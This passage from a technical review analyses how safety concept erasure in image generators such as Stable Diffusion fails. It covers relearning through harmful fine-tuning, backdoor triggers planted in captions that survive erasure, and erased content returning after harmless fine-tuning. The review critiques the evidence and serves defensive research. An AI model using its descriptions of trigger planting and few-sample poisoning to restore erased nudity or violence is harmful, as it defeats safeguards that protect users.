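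In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator from scratch on datasets with 0 to 9.6 percent unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 26.4 percent and levelled off, even though more than 90 percent of the images in every dataset were harmless. The increase appeared only with adversarial prompts. The comparison with fine-tuning is rough, and none of these models had undergone erasure.

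### Planting a trigger is a different attack

Much of the research on poisoned image generators concerns backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output of the attacker's choice when the input contains a secret trigger. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by fine-tuning a clean model.

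Braun and colleagues tested whether a trigger planted in a model before a concept is erased would survive the erasure. In the version that needs no access to the weights, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captioned web images for 100,000 steps. In one percent of the image-caption pairs, the image showed the unwanted concept and the caption contained a meaningless string of letters. Acting as a well-meaning third party, the researchers then erased the concept and added the string to the start of each of I2P's 931 sexual prompts. In other versions, the attacker edits the weights directly. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. "Deep edit" trains the trigger into all layers of the image network, and Receler is an erasure method that searches for adversarial prompts during training.

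| Erasure method | Clean model, then erasure | Poisoned data, then erasure | Deep edit, then erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 503 |

Poisoned data doubled detections on average, but the effect depended heavily on the erasure method. Detections rose more than sixfold with RECE and fell with ESD and AdvUnlearn. In a parallel test on celebrities' faces, the trigger brought back the erased person in 80 percent of images after RECE and in almost none after AdvUnlearn. The UCE result fits the formula for UCE's edit, which changes a token's output in proportion to its overlap with the erased name. A meaningless string probably has little overlap with "nudity", so the edit would leave most of the planted link in place.

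On the newer FLUX.1-dev, Braun and colleagues tested only the versions of the attack that need access to the weights, so there is no corresponding result for poisoned data. The deep edit raised detections from 275 to 761 after erasure with ESD and from 245 to 702 after erasure with UCE.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, used an everyday request as the trigger. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on hateful memes captioned as photos of a cat or a dog, then asked the model for that animal. Five image-caption pairs were enough for some memes, and with 20 pairs the pictures closely resembled the intended meme in all cases. The researchers also got nudity from a harmless request, but they showed only sample images and gave no rate. In their scenario, which does not involve erasure, the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning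 run and passes the finished model to an unsuspecting service.

The attack was hard to confine to one caption. After training on one meme under the caption for cats, the model also produced the meme when asked for dogs, trucks and airplanes, and its FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9. Adding a harmless dog picture to the training set made the model produce dogs again when asked and lowered its FID to 49.4. Adding pictures of cartoon cars, even ten of them, did not bring the dogs back. This fits the gradient argument, since the ordinary pairs counteracted the harmful ones only for subjects similar to their own.

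*It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* introduces a related method called *Dogged Backdoor Attack*. The attacker adds imperceptible triggers to a small part of the training data. Even after the developer unlearns those samples, the model can still generate the erased concept. The reported success rate of 91 percent is for Van Gogh's painting style, so it is little evidence of how well the attack works for nudity or violence.

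Relearning works without a trigger. The captions describe the harmful images, and training restores $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, the prediction that erasure had changed. Ordinary requests for the erased content then work again for every user of the model. A backdoor instead pairs the harmful image with an unrelated caption $c^\dagger$, and training changes the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^\dagger)$. Relearning is much easier to discover. A company that runs I2P on a customer's finished model should see the inappropriate rate go up, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless it guessed the trigger.

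### What researchers have tested

Experiments on hidden mixtures are rare. Most fine-tuning tests use sets that are openly harmful or entirely harmless, as the main designs show.

| Source | Fine-tuning data | Erasure | Closest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All harmful or all harmless | Before fine-tuning | Weight holder |
| *Patronus* | Sexually explicit | Own defence, before fine-tuning | Weight holder |
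| Kim, Choi and colleagues | All harmless | Before fine-tuning | None |
| Li and colleagues | Explicit pairs make up 0 to 100 percent | Before fine-tuning | Customer, but without disguise |
| Braun and colleagues | 1 percent of pairs carry a trigger | After fine-tuning | Planter |
| Wu and colleagues | Memes with false captions | None | Supplier of a finished model |

Li and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely resembles a customer's situation. They took ordinary fine-tuning sets and replaced a growing share of the pictures with explicit ones, drawn from a collection of 452 pairs. With most of the erasure methods they tested, the rate of inappropriate images came close to the original model's once a fifth of the set was harmful. They did not disguise the explicit pictures or pass them through an upload filter, so they measured the effect of training on such a mixture but did not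 test whether a customer could get it accepted for training.

The planter is harder to assess because no experiment in the table tests correctly captioned harmful pairs that get past a data collector and into the training of an already erased model. Braun and colleagues tested a small share of poisoned pairs in a large dataset, but they poisoned the model before erasing the concept and needed a trigger to bring it back. The planter also has the least control over the contamination ratio, since the collector may add any number of ordinary pictures.

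Broader overviews have the same gap. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as related attacks, but the earlier survey they list on harmful fine-tuning covers only language models. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) groups known attacks on erased image generators by whether they use prompts, intervene during image generation or work on the weights, including by fine-tuning. It does not mention planted training data.

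The open mixtures still give some idea of what would happen after imperfect screening. Suppose a fifth of an uploaded set is harmful and a filter removes 90 percent of the harmful pairs but no ordinary ones. About 2.4 percent of the remaining set would then be harmful. Experiments at that ratio would predict the outcome if the harmful pairs the filter misses are as effective as those it removes. The missed pairs may be less effective, because a picture that a nudity detector fails to recognise may also teach the model less about nudity.

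## How few harmful samples bring nudity and violence back

A fine-tuning set that is 2 percent harmful may contain two harmful images or two thousand, and the training program may use each of them once or fifty times. "A few samples" can therefore mean several things. Suppose a set has $N$ image-caption pairs, $n$ of them harmful, and the program trains for $S$ steps on batches of $B$ pairs. The contamination ratio is $\rho=n/N$, and the program can be expected to draw a harmful pair

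$$H=\rho\,S\,B$$

times, counting repeats. On average it draws each harmful image $SB/N$ times.

If 20 images in a set of 100 are harmful, the contamination ratio is 20 percent. A run of 200 steps with a batch size of one then draws harmful images 40 times, twice for each image. If the same 20 images are in a set of 1,000, the ratio falls to 2 percent and the run draws harmful images about four times, so it never uses most of them. An attacker who plants images on the web controls only $n$, the number of harmful images.

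### Training on harmful images alone

Gao and colleagues trained their erased models on sets that were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so each training step in a harmful run used at least one harmful image. The newer generator FLUX.1 produced all the training images. One harmful set came from a single prompt and the other from five, while the harmless set showed subjects such as pets, furniture and trees. The paper doesn't give the number of images in each set or the batch size.

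The table shows the percentage of test images with nudity. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 97.2 percent. ESD-f is a variant of ESD that trains all the weights of the image network. The number after each ESD variant is the erasure strength $\kappa$.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | One harmful prompt, 300 steps | Five harmful prompts, 100 steps | Five harmful prompts, 300 steps | Harmless, 100 steps | Harmless, 300 steps |
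|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, 1 | 6.3 | 53.5 | 21.8 | 34.5 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| ESD-u, 3 | 3.5 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| ESD-f, 3 | 6.3 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| SDD | 1.4 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 54.2 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 57.7 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The harmless runs serve as a control, because any fine-tuning can disturb an erasure. With ESD-u at strength 1, the score rose by 47.2 points in 300 steps on the single-prompt set and by 8.5 points on harmless pictures, so the harmful set added a difference of 38.7 points. For SDD, the difference was 40.8 points after 100 steps on the five-prompt set. Across all six models, the difference ranged from 10 to 45 points after 300 steps.

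Some of that difference may come from training on pictures of people rather than from nudity, because the harmless set contained no people. A set of clothed portraits would have been a stricter control.

Papers use different prompts and detectors, so it helps to express relearning as a share of what erasure had removed:

$$r=\frac{R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{erased}}}{R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{erased}}}$$

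Each $R$ is the model's score at that stage. An $r$ of 0 means fine-tuning brought nothing back, and 1 means it restored the original score. The highest $r$ in Gao and colleagues' experiment is 0.60, for ESD-f after 200 steps on the five-prompt set. For RECE, $r$ never exceeded 0.19, and its score after 300 steps on the single-prompt set was less than half of UCE's.

Much of the relearning happened in the first 50 steps on the single-prompt set, by which point the score was 47.9 percent for ESD-f and 43.0 percent for SDD. Neither score rose by more than about 12 points in the next 250 steps.

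A low score before fine-tuning did not predict a low score afterwards. SDD had the best starting score of the six, at 1.4 percent, but was above 50 percent after 100 steps on either harmful set. A stronger ESD erasure starts with a larger error, but the size of the initial error did not reliably predict the final score either. On the five-prompt set, ESD-u relearned faster at strength 3 than at strength 1, but their scores were nearly the same after 300 steps. On the single-prompt set, the weaker erasure ended up 18 points worse.

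More varied harmful prompts gave no consistent advantage either. After 100 steps, the five-prompt set had brought back more nudity than the single-prompt set in five of the six models, but after 300 steps the single-prompt set was ahead in four and tied in one. A single prompt was thus enough to bring nudity back across a list of different test prompts. This does not mean that a single image would be enough, since one prompt can produce any number of images.

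### How far to trust those scores

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the size of a commonly used nudity subset of I2P as 142 prompts, which matches the size that Gao and colleagues' scores imply. Their scores all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 142, which also suggests that each comes from a single training run, because averages over several runs would rarely all do so. With 142 images, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain small differences between methods but not a rise from 1.4 to 57.0 percent.

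Some curves are also uneven. On the single-prompt set, ESD-f scored 51.4 percent after 100 steps, 40.1 after 200 and 59.9 after 300. Gao and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion's own safety checker as a second test, and its scores show the same dip, at 48.6, 38.7 and 58.5 percent. Because the dip appears in both tests, the pictures must have changed, and it is not an error of one detector. Stopping at 200 steps would have made relearning look much weaker.

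The measured recovery depends on the detector. For ESD-f after 300 steps on the five-prompt set, the nudity detector gives $r=0.54$. The safety checker flagged 71.1 percent of the original model's images, 8.5 percent after erasure and 57.7 percent after retraining, so $r=0.79$. Gao and colleagues report an average harmfulness score from a third detector, which was 42.3 for the original model, 11.3 after erasure and 49.9 after retraining. By this measure, the retrained model's images were more harmful than the original's. The last two detectors cover unsafe content in general, which may explain part of the disagreement.

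Gao and colleagues show sample pictures but give no scores for SDXL, a larger model from 2023. After 100 fine-tuning steps on the five-prompt set, SDXL models that had nudity erased with ESD-u or UCE produced it again.

*GIFT* also relies on sample pictures for its test of explicit content, but it gives more detail about the number of images. It divided 40 explicit images between training the defence and attacking it. If the split was equal, as in a parallel test on painting styles, the attack used 20. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 model whose explicit content had been erased with ESD quickly produced it again. The pictures show the model's output after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. Even with a batch size of one, 500 steps would use each of 20 images 25 times.

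With so much repetition, a model may start copying its training images. Copying would raise the inappropriate rate just as relearning does, even though the model could produce only a few pictures. The test on painting styles suggests that relearning comes first. After 100 steps on 20 paintings in Van Gogh's style, the ESD model could paint a cat in that style without having been trained to do so. With more training, its pictures moved closer to the training images and matched their prompts less well. Nudity may behave differently, but researchers who use few distinct images should check for copying before counting every harmful picture as evidence of relearning.

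### Relearning in 20 steps

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, used a much shorter run. They took a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model from which ESD-u had erased nudity and trained it on harmful images for 20 steps. The inappropriate rate rose from 25 to 34 percent, compared with 44 percent for the unerased model, so $r$ is 0.47. If they used a batch size of one, as they did when training their own defence, the model was trained on at most 20 distinct harmful images.

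Li and colleagues write that as few as 20 harmful steps "can largely recover" a model's unsafe capability. Pan and colleagues' figures show a recovery of only about half of what erasure removed, and even that is uncertain. They tested each model on 100 prompts, so with one image per prompt the rise is nine images. Two independent samples from the same model would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Comparing the two models on the same prompts may make the result somewhat more reliable than this calculation suggests. Their other automatic score rose less, from 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the unerased model.

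The test may also have been easier than I2P. Pan and colleagues had a language model write the prompts for the harmful training images, and a score that appears in two of their tables indicates that the same language model wrote the test prompts. A model could do well on this test by relearning that kind of request. Rapid relearning is still plausible, because Gao and colleagues' ESD-u model at strength 1 went from 6.3 percent to between 19 and 23 percent on I2P prompts in 50 steps.

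### Measuring speed without choosing a stopping point

A result after 20 steps and a result after 300 are hard to compare, and the ranking of methods can change in between. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that covers the whole run. They retrain the erased model on the harmful set $D_h$, and at every step they record how far its loss is above a reference value $L^*$. The sum is the relearning convergence delay:

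$$\mathrm{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl[L(\theta_t;D_h)-L^*\bigr]$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps of retraining. For the image generators, the reference is the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the gap starts at 1, the sum approaches 2 when the gap halves at each step and 10 when it shrinks by a tenth at each step, so a higher value means slower relearning.

Tran and Woo report a relearning delay of 538 for ESD and 530 for SalUn. When they added noise to the weights during ESD's training, the nudity score before relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.22, but the delay also fell, to 524. As with SDD, a lower nudity score before relearning did not mean slower relearning.

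The measure has two drawbacks for comparing erasure methods. A model whose gap starts at 2 and halves at each step gets a sum of 4, while one that starts at 1 gets a sum of 2, although both need the same number of steps to close 99 percent of the gap. A model can therefore get a longer delay, and so a better score, from a bad starting point as well as from slow learning. The measure is also based on the training loss rather than a count of harmful pictures. A small drop in loss could bring back many such pictures or none, so a difference of 1.4 percent is little evidence about safety.

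### Harmful images in an ordinary set

Only Li and colleagues varied the share of harmful images in the fine-tuning set. As the previous section described, most of their erased models came close to the original model's rate of inappropriate images once that share reached 20 percent. Their usual run had 200 steps with one image each, so about 40 steps used a harmful image. One set had 100 pairs from a public archive of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, so it contained 20 harmful images, each used about twice. The other set, with pictures of people and artistic styles, seems to have had 200 pairs, in which case it contained 40 harmful images, each used about once.

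These results are based on more data than the ones above. Li and colleagues used all 931 sexual prompts in I2P and averaged their main results over three training runs.

The ordinary images also weakened the erasure, so those 40 draws don't account for the whole recovery. How much they weakened it depended on the set. AdvUnlearn's inappropriate rate was 1.8 percent before fine-tuning, compared with 36.0 percent for the original model. Training on the 100-pair set with no harmful images raised it to 29.8 percent, about 6 points below the original model's rate. On the other set, the rate without harmful images was 10.4 percent, about 26 points below the original, so a harmful share of 20 percent had to produce a much larger increase to reach the original rate.

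Harmless images help explain why Gao and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Li and colleagues'. After 50 steps on only harmful images, Gao and colleagues' models had recovered just 7 to 46 percent of the erased content. Li and colleagues sampled harmful images fewer times, but they also trained for 160 steps on ordinary images, and most of their models came close to the original. With ESD, the harmless images alone brought back 34 percent of the erased content on one of their sets and 52 percent on the other. Gao and colleagues' harmless set, which contained no people, brought back only 9 percent for ESD-u at strength 1. At least one of Li and colleagues' sets included people. The training settings and test prompts may account for some of the remaining difference.

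Li and colleagues replaced ordinary pictures with harmful ones and kept the size of the set and the length of training fixed. The ratio of harmful images, the number of distinct harmful images and the number of harmful draws during training therefore all rose together. The effect attributed to a 20 percent ratio could equally come from having 20 to 40 harmful images, or from 40 harmful draws. Adding ordinary pictures should protect the model if the ratio drives the effect, but if the number of draws does, it helps only until someone trains for longer.

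The difference matters for the screened set in the previous section, in which 2.4 percent of the pairs were harmful. With a batch size of one, a 200-step run on such a set would make about five harmful draws, and reaching 40 would take about 1,700 steps. It is unknown whether 40 harmful draws spread over 1,700 steps would do as much damage as 40 over 200. The ordinary steps in between might partly undo the harmful ones, or they might weaken the erasure further, as Li and colleagues' harmless runs suggest.

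### Violence

Pan and colleagues also deliberately retrained an erased model on violence, the only such experiment among the studies cited here. They started with a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model from which ESD-x had erased violence. Before retraining, 23 percent of its images counted as inappropriate, compared with 40 percent for the unerased model. After 20 steps on violent images, the rate was 33 percent, which gives $r=0.59$, slightly more than for nudity.

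There is reason to doubt that figure, because with 100 images per model, a difference of at least ten images would arise by chance about one time in nine. Reliably detecting a true rise from 23 to 33 percent would take about 300 images from each model.

Pan and colleagues also trained the unerased model on the same kind of violent images, and its rate rose from 40 to 46 percent. Part of the erased model's ten-point rise may therefore be a general effect of training on violent pictures. For nudity, the unerased model's rate rose by only two points. Pan and colleagues did not train the erased models on harmless images, so it is also unclear how much their rates would have risen with ordinary data.

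The scoring adds further doubt. An image counted as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, so a nude figure or a gas mask could count in the violence test. Pan and colleagues also asked three people to judge images from the unmodified model. The three marked an average of 8 percent of the images for violence prompts as harmful, while the detectors flagged 40 percent. After 20 steps of training on violent images, the people still marked 8 percent, but the detectors' figure had risen by six points. The people may have applied a stricter standard, since they also marked very few sexual images. No human ratings exist for the model from which ESD had erased violence, so the only evidence for its ten-point rise comes from the detectors.

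Pan and colleagues' other automatic score barely distinguishes the model with violence erased from the unerased model. On the violence prompts, the erased model scored 0.47 before retraining and 0.49 after, while the unerased model scored 0.52.

Violence should return by the same process as nudity, because the training loss treats both the same way. It could return at a different speed, though, because violence covers a wider range of scenes and learning one kind may do little to bring back the others. Erasure also removes less violence than nudity, so the return of violence would be a smaller effect to measure.

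The more recent papers do not test whether harmful retraining brings violence back. Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *GIFT* tested harmful retraining only on sexual content. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* covers violence, with 101 prompts and Q16 as the detector, but it tests whether adversarial prompts can get around the erasure without changing the weights.

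### What nobody has measured

The table compares the four quantities across the nudity experiments. For Li and colleagues, it shows the run with a 20 percent contamination ratio.

| Source | Distinct harmful images | Contamination ratio | Steps | Harmful draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Not reported | 100% | 50 to 300 | At least 50 to 300 |
| *GIFT* | Probably 20 | 100% | 500 to 2,500 | At least 500 to 2,500 |
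| Pan and colleagues | At most 20, if the batch size was one | 100% | 20 | 20, if the batch size was one |
| Li and colleagues | 20 or about 40 | 20% | 200 | About 40 |

None of the studies cited here measured the fewest distinct harmful images needed to bring nudity back, at any contamination ratio. The low numbers in the table come from experiments designed to answer other questions. Twenty images were enough for some relearning when the training set contained nothing else, as when someone trains a downloaded model at home. The studies give no comparable figure for an attacker who plants a few images in a collection of thousands.

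To find it, researchers would have to change one quantity at a time. Adding ordinary images lowers the proportion of harmful ones without changing the number of distinct harmful images. If researchers also lengthen the run in proportion to the larger dataset, the number of harmful draws stays constant too, and any remaining change comes from the dilution or from the extra ordinary training. They could distinguish these two effects with a run of the same length on the ordinary images alone. The ordinary images should include people, because the choice of harmless data affected the results above so much.

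This section also has little evidence on newer image generators. Apart from the sample pictures from SDXL, all its evidence on retraining erased models with harmful images comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *TEA* (2026) presents an erasure method that changes the text encoder, with results on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper leaves relearning from a small amount of data outside its scope and describes resistance to such fine-tuning as an important direction for future work.

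## The return of erased content after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring erased content back even when every training image is harmless, an effect that researchers call concept resurgence. Any experiment on poisoning therefore needs a control run with only harmless images, like Gao and colleagues', because the poison can account only for erased content that returns beyond the level seen in the control.

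The size of the excess depends on the ordinary images. If poisoned training brought AdvUnlearn back to the original model's rate in the tests by Li and colleagues, the excess would be about 6 points with ordinary images from DiffusionDB, the archive of Stable Diffusion pictures, and about 26 points with ordinary images from DreamBench++, the set with people and artistic styles. The final rate would be the same, but the ordinary images would cause most of the increase with DiffusionDB, while the harmful images would cause most of it with DreamBench++.

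An erased model rarely produces much more nudity after fine-tuning than the original model did. When clean data alone restores most of that nudity, poisoned data can add little more, so a small excess over clean fine-tuning doesn't mean that the harmful images were ineffective.

### How much clean data restores

Li and colleagues fine-tuned five erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on clean images from each of these two sets. The table gives the inappropriate rate for sexual prompts, averaged over three runs, with the recovered share $r$ in parentheses. The last two rows are variants of Pan and colleagues' defence.

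| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% (34%) | 22.1% (52%) |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% (81%) | 33.4% (89%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% (25%) | 29.8% (82%) |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% (52%) | 24.7% (60%) |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% (36%) | 28.3% (57%) |

Every model produced more of the erased content on both sets. A second test, with different prompts and a different classifier, showed a smaller return. In that test, AdvUnlearn recovered 66 percent on DiffusionDB, compared with 82 percent in the first.

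Fine-tuning on harmless images left the original model, from which nothing had been erased, about as likely to draw nudity as before, or slightly less likely. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with four personalisation methods, using pictures of a dog, paintings, Pokémon and faces, and its nudity rate stayed between 32.4 and 36.5 percent. Kim, Choi and colleagues used more explicit prompts, and the rate fell from 56.5 percent to between 47 and 53 percent. The increase in the erased models must therefore come from damage to the erasure.

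### Similar images restore more

Kim, Choi and colleagues compared three sets of cartoon images. The Pokémon set contains no people, the Naruto set does, and the third, from the drawing site Danbooru, is sometimes suggestive. The researchers checked by hand that none of the images openly showed exposed body parts. They then fine-tuned models from which SDD or ESD had erased nudity, using LoRA for both the erasure and the fine-tuning. In the SDD models, fine-tuning raised the share of generated images with exposed body parts from 3.7 percent to 21.3 percent with Pokémon, 27.5 with Naruto and 38.5 with Danbooru. In the ESD models, the share rose from 4.5 percent to 12.0, 14.0 and 25.3 percent. A nudity filter should let the Danbooru set through, yet fine-tuning the SDD models on it restored two thirds of the nudity that the erasure had removed.

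In fine-tuning runs with 5 to 848 Pokémon images, larger sets eventually led to more unsafe pictures. With smaller sets, the number of unsafe pictures rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) had a language model list ten concepts related to an erased one. They then took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which that concept had been erased and fine-tuned it on the ten concepts one after another, starting with the most similar. For "golf ball", the list ran from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used 50 images of each concept, generated with Stable Diffusion 3. A picture of a golf club may well include a ball, which would put the erased concept into the "harmless" training data, so the researchers told the generator to leave balls out and removed any images in which a classifier still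 found one.

After ESD-u had erased golf balls from a model, the classifier found a ball in none of the test images. It found one in 34 percent of them after fine-tuning on four concepts, 53 percent after seven and 54 percent after ten. The most similar concepts always came first, so the later ones may have added little because they were less similar or because the model had already recovered what it could. Fine-tuning on the concepts in reverse order would help to separate these two explanations.

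The researchers sum up each run with a revival point, the number of concepts after which the model passes two thresholds. The classifier must find the erased concept in at least 30 percent of images, and the CLIP score must come within 0.02 of the original model's. A model can pass the first threshold by a wide margin and still miss the second, as the nudity results in *The Illusion of Unlearning* show. ESD reached its revival point after two concepts. MACE and Receler never reached theirs and so count as stable, but detected nudity rose from 16 to 70 percent for MACE and from 0 to 61 percent for Receler. Their CLIP scores stayed below the threshold because their images still matched the prompts poorly. For safety, the detection rate is the better guide, since an image that matches its prompt poorly can still contain nudity.

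### Hate, violence and self-harm

The widest comparison of erasure methods does not cover nudity. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe themes (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each resulting model for 1,000 steps on other material of the same kind, such as celebrities who had not been erased.

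For the unsafe themes, the fine-tuning set came from I2P prompts for which Q16 had flagged none of ten generated images. The test used I2P prompts on the four themes, limited to prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least seven of ten images. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 test images that contained the erased content before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff balances forgetting against retention in a two-level optimisation. Scissorhands finds the weights that matter most for the unwanted content, then retrains them.

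| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
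| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

SDD has no score for the unsafe themes because erasing them left the model unable to produce any usable images.

In the last column, four methods end between 84 and 88 percent, regardless of where they started. That is probably close to the unmodified model's score, which the table doesn't include. If so, ESD, Scissorhands and EraseDiff lost nearly all of their earlier gains. SalUn had hardly erased the themes before fine-tuning, so its small rise isn't evidence of stability. The same is partly true of UCE's tiny rise, since its model still produced unsafe images for 65 percent of the prompts before fine-tuning. Only MACE removed much of the unsafe content and kept it from returning.

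The fine-tuning images were harmless by Q16's standard, but they came from the same collection of prompts as the test. The models may have relearned how to follow that style of prompt, and the themes may have come back with it. Kim, Choi and colleagues avoided this overlap. They erased harmful concepts with ESD, fine-tuned on their cartoon sets and used Q16 to score the results on prompts chosen to produce harmful scenes. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the share of images flagged as harmful from 41.4 percent to 60.3 percent on Pokémon and 70.1 percent on Naruto. The original model's share was 82.0 percent, so even the Pokémon set brought back nearly half of what the erasure had removed. The researchers caution that Q16 makes many mistakes, but a rise of 19 to 29 points is hard to attribute to those mistakes alone.

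Some erased content returned after very short fine-tuning runs. In a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, a detector recognised the erased faces in 12 percent of images after 20 steps on 250 pictures of other people. Suriyakumar and colleagues also saw erased objects appear when they had requested something else, such as a car instead of an airplane, but in fewer than one percent of cases. They attribute the return to overlap between the erased content and the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and prove this for a simplified linear model.

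### Which weights change, and when the content returns

The most quoted result for nudity depends on how the developer carried out the erasure. Kim, Choi and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD in the form of a LoRA add-on, then fine-tuned on Pokémon images with a second add-on. The share of images with nudity rose almost eightfold, from 0.74 to 5.78 percent. The original model's share was 33.4 percent, so only about 15 percent of the erased nudity came back.

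When the researchers erased nudity by training all the weights and then fine-tuned with LoRA, the share of images flagged for nudity rose only from 1.80 to 2.28 percent. The share flagged by a broader classifier of unsafe images fell slightly, from 9.20 to 8.92 percent. The researchers warn that their nudity detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, so a change of half a point means little. When they trained all the weights for both erasure and fine-tuning, the nudity share rose from 1.80 to 2.88 percent.

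They suggest that LoRA erasure is fragile because it removes the content more aggressively. Another possible reason is that a second LoRA can cancel it exactly. The erasure adds a low-rank matrix $BA$ to the weights, and another add-on of the same rank can learn $-BA$. A low-rank add-on usually can't exactly cancel a change to the full weights.

One of their experiments supports the idea of cancellation. They trained an add-on on five photographs of sneakers with the safety add-on attached, then removed the safety add-on and attached the sneaker add-on to the original model. The combined model produced harmful images 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they trained the sneaker add-on without the safety add-on. Both runs used the same photographs, so the sneaker add-on trained with the safety add-on must have learned to counteract the erasure. With the erasure gone, it made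 the original model more likely to produce harmful content.

The timing fits this account. During fine-tuning on Pokémon, unsafe images became more common within the first few hundred steps, while the cartoon style took longer to appear. A user who stops before the model has learned the style may therefore already have lost the protection. But in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a UCE-edited model on Naruto images with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and found that the protection failed at about the same time as the new style appeared, by step 800. They followed only one prompt, however, while Kim, Choi and colleagues tracked how often unsafe images appeared across many outputs.

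Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, made resistance to harmless fine-tuning part of a benchmark, alongside safety, image quality and how well pictures follow their prompts. Their robustness score is

$$R_{\text{SPQR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the percentage of harmful images. No change gives 0.5, a rise of two points gives 0.12, and a score above 0.5 means that the model became safer. Unfortunately, the published scores don't all fit the formula. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 corresponds to 0.2 percent harmful images, but its robustness score of 0.726 would require a drop of about one percentage point. Unless the two scores come from different prompts, that is impossible. The rankings may still be informative, but it would be unwise to convert the scores back into percentages.

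On Stable Diffusion 1.5, after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, RECE ranked first with 0.98 and UCE second with 0.94, while AdvUnlearn scored 0.16 and Forget-Me-Not 0.15. Captions also had a large effect, which someone inspecting only the pictures would have no reason to expect. With photographs of the same kind captioned in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, the average fell to 0.57 for UCE and from 0.68 to 0.29 for ESD.

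LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning for six of the eleven methods, including ESD, which scored 0.95 after LoRA and 0.68 after full fine-tuning. This agrees with the finding that LoRA had almost no effect after full erasure. But LoRA's advantage may come partly from shorter training, since its runs made one to three passes through the data and the full runs made ten to twenty. Larger LoRA add-ons also did more damage, with UCE's score falling from 0.92 at rank 4 to 0.67 at rank 16.

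### Newer generators

Most of these results come from models released in 2022, but the effect isn't limited to them. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD reduced the rate for Suriyakumar and colleagues' unsafe themes to 15.5 percent, and harmless fine-tuning raised it to 78.0 percent. Alam and colleagues compared ESD and UCE on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. UCE did better on all three, scoring between 0.85 and 0.91 after training on everyday photographs, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for ESD. With captions in other languages, ESD scored close to 0.3 on every model.

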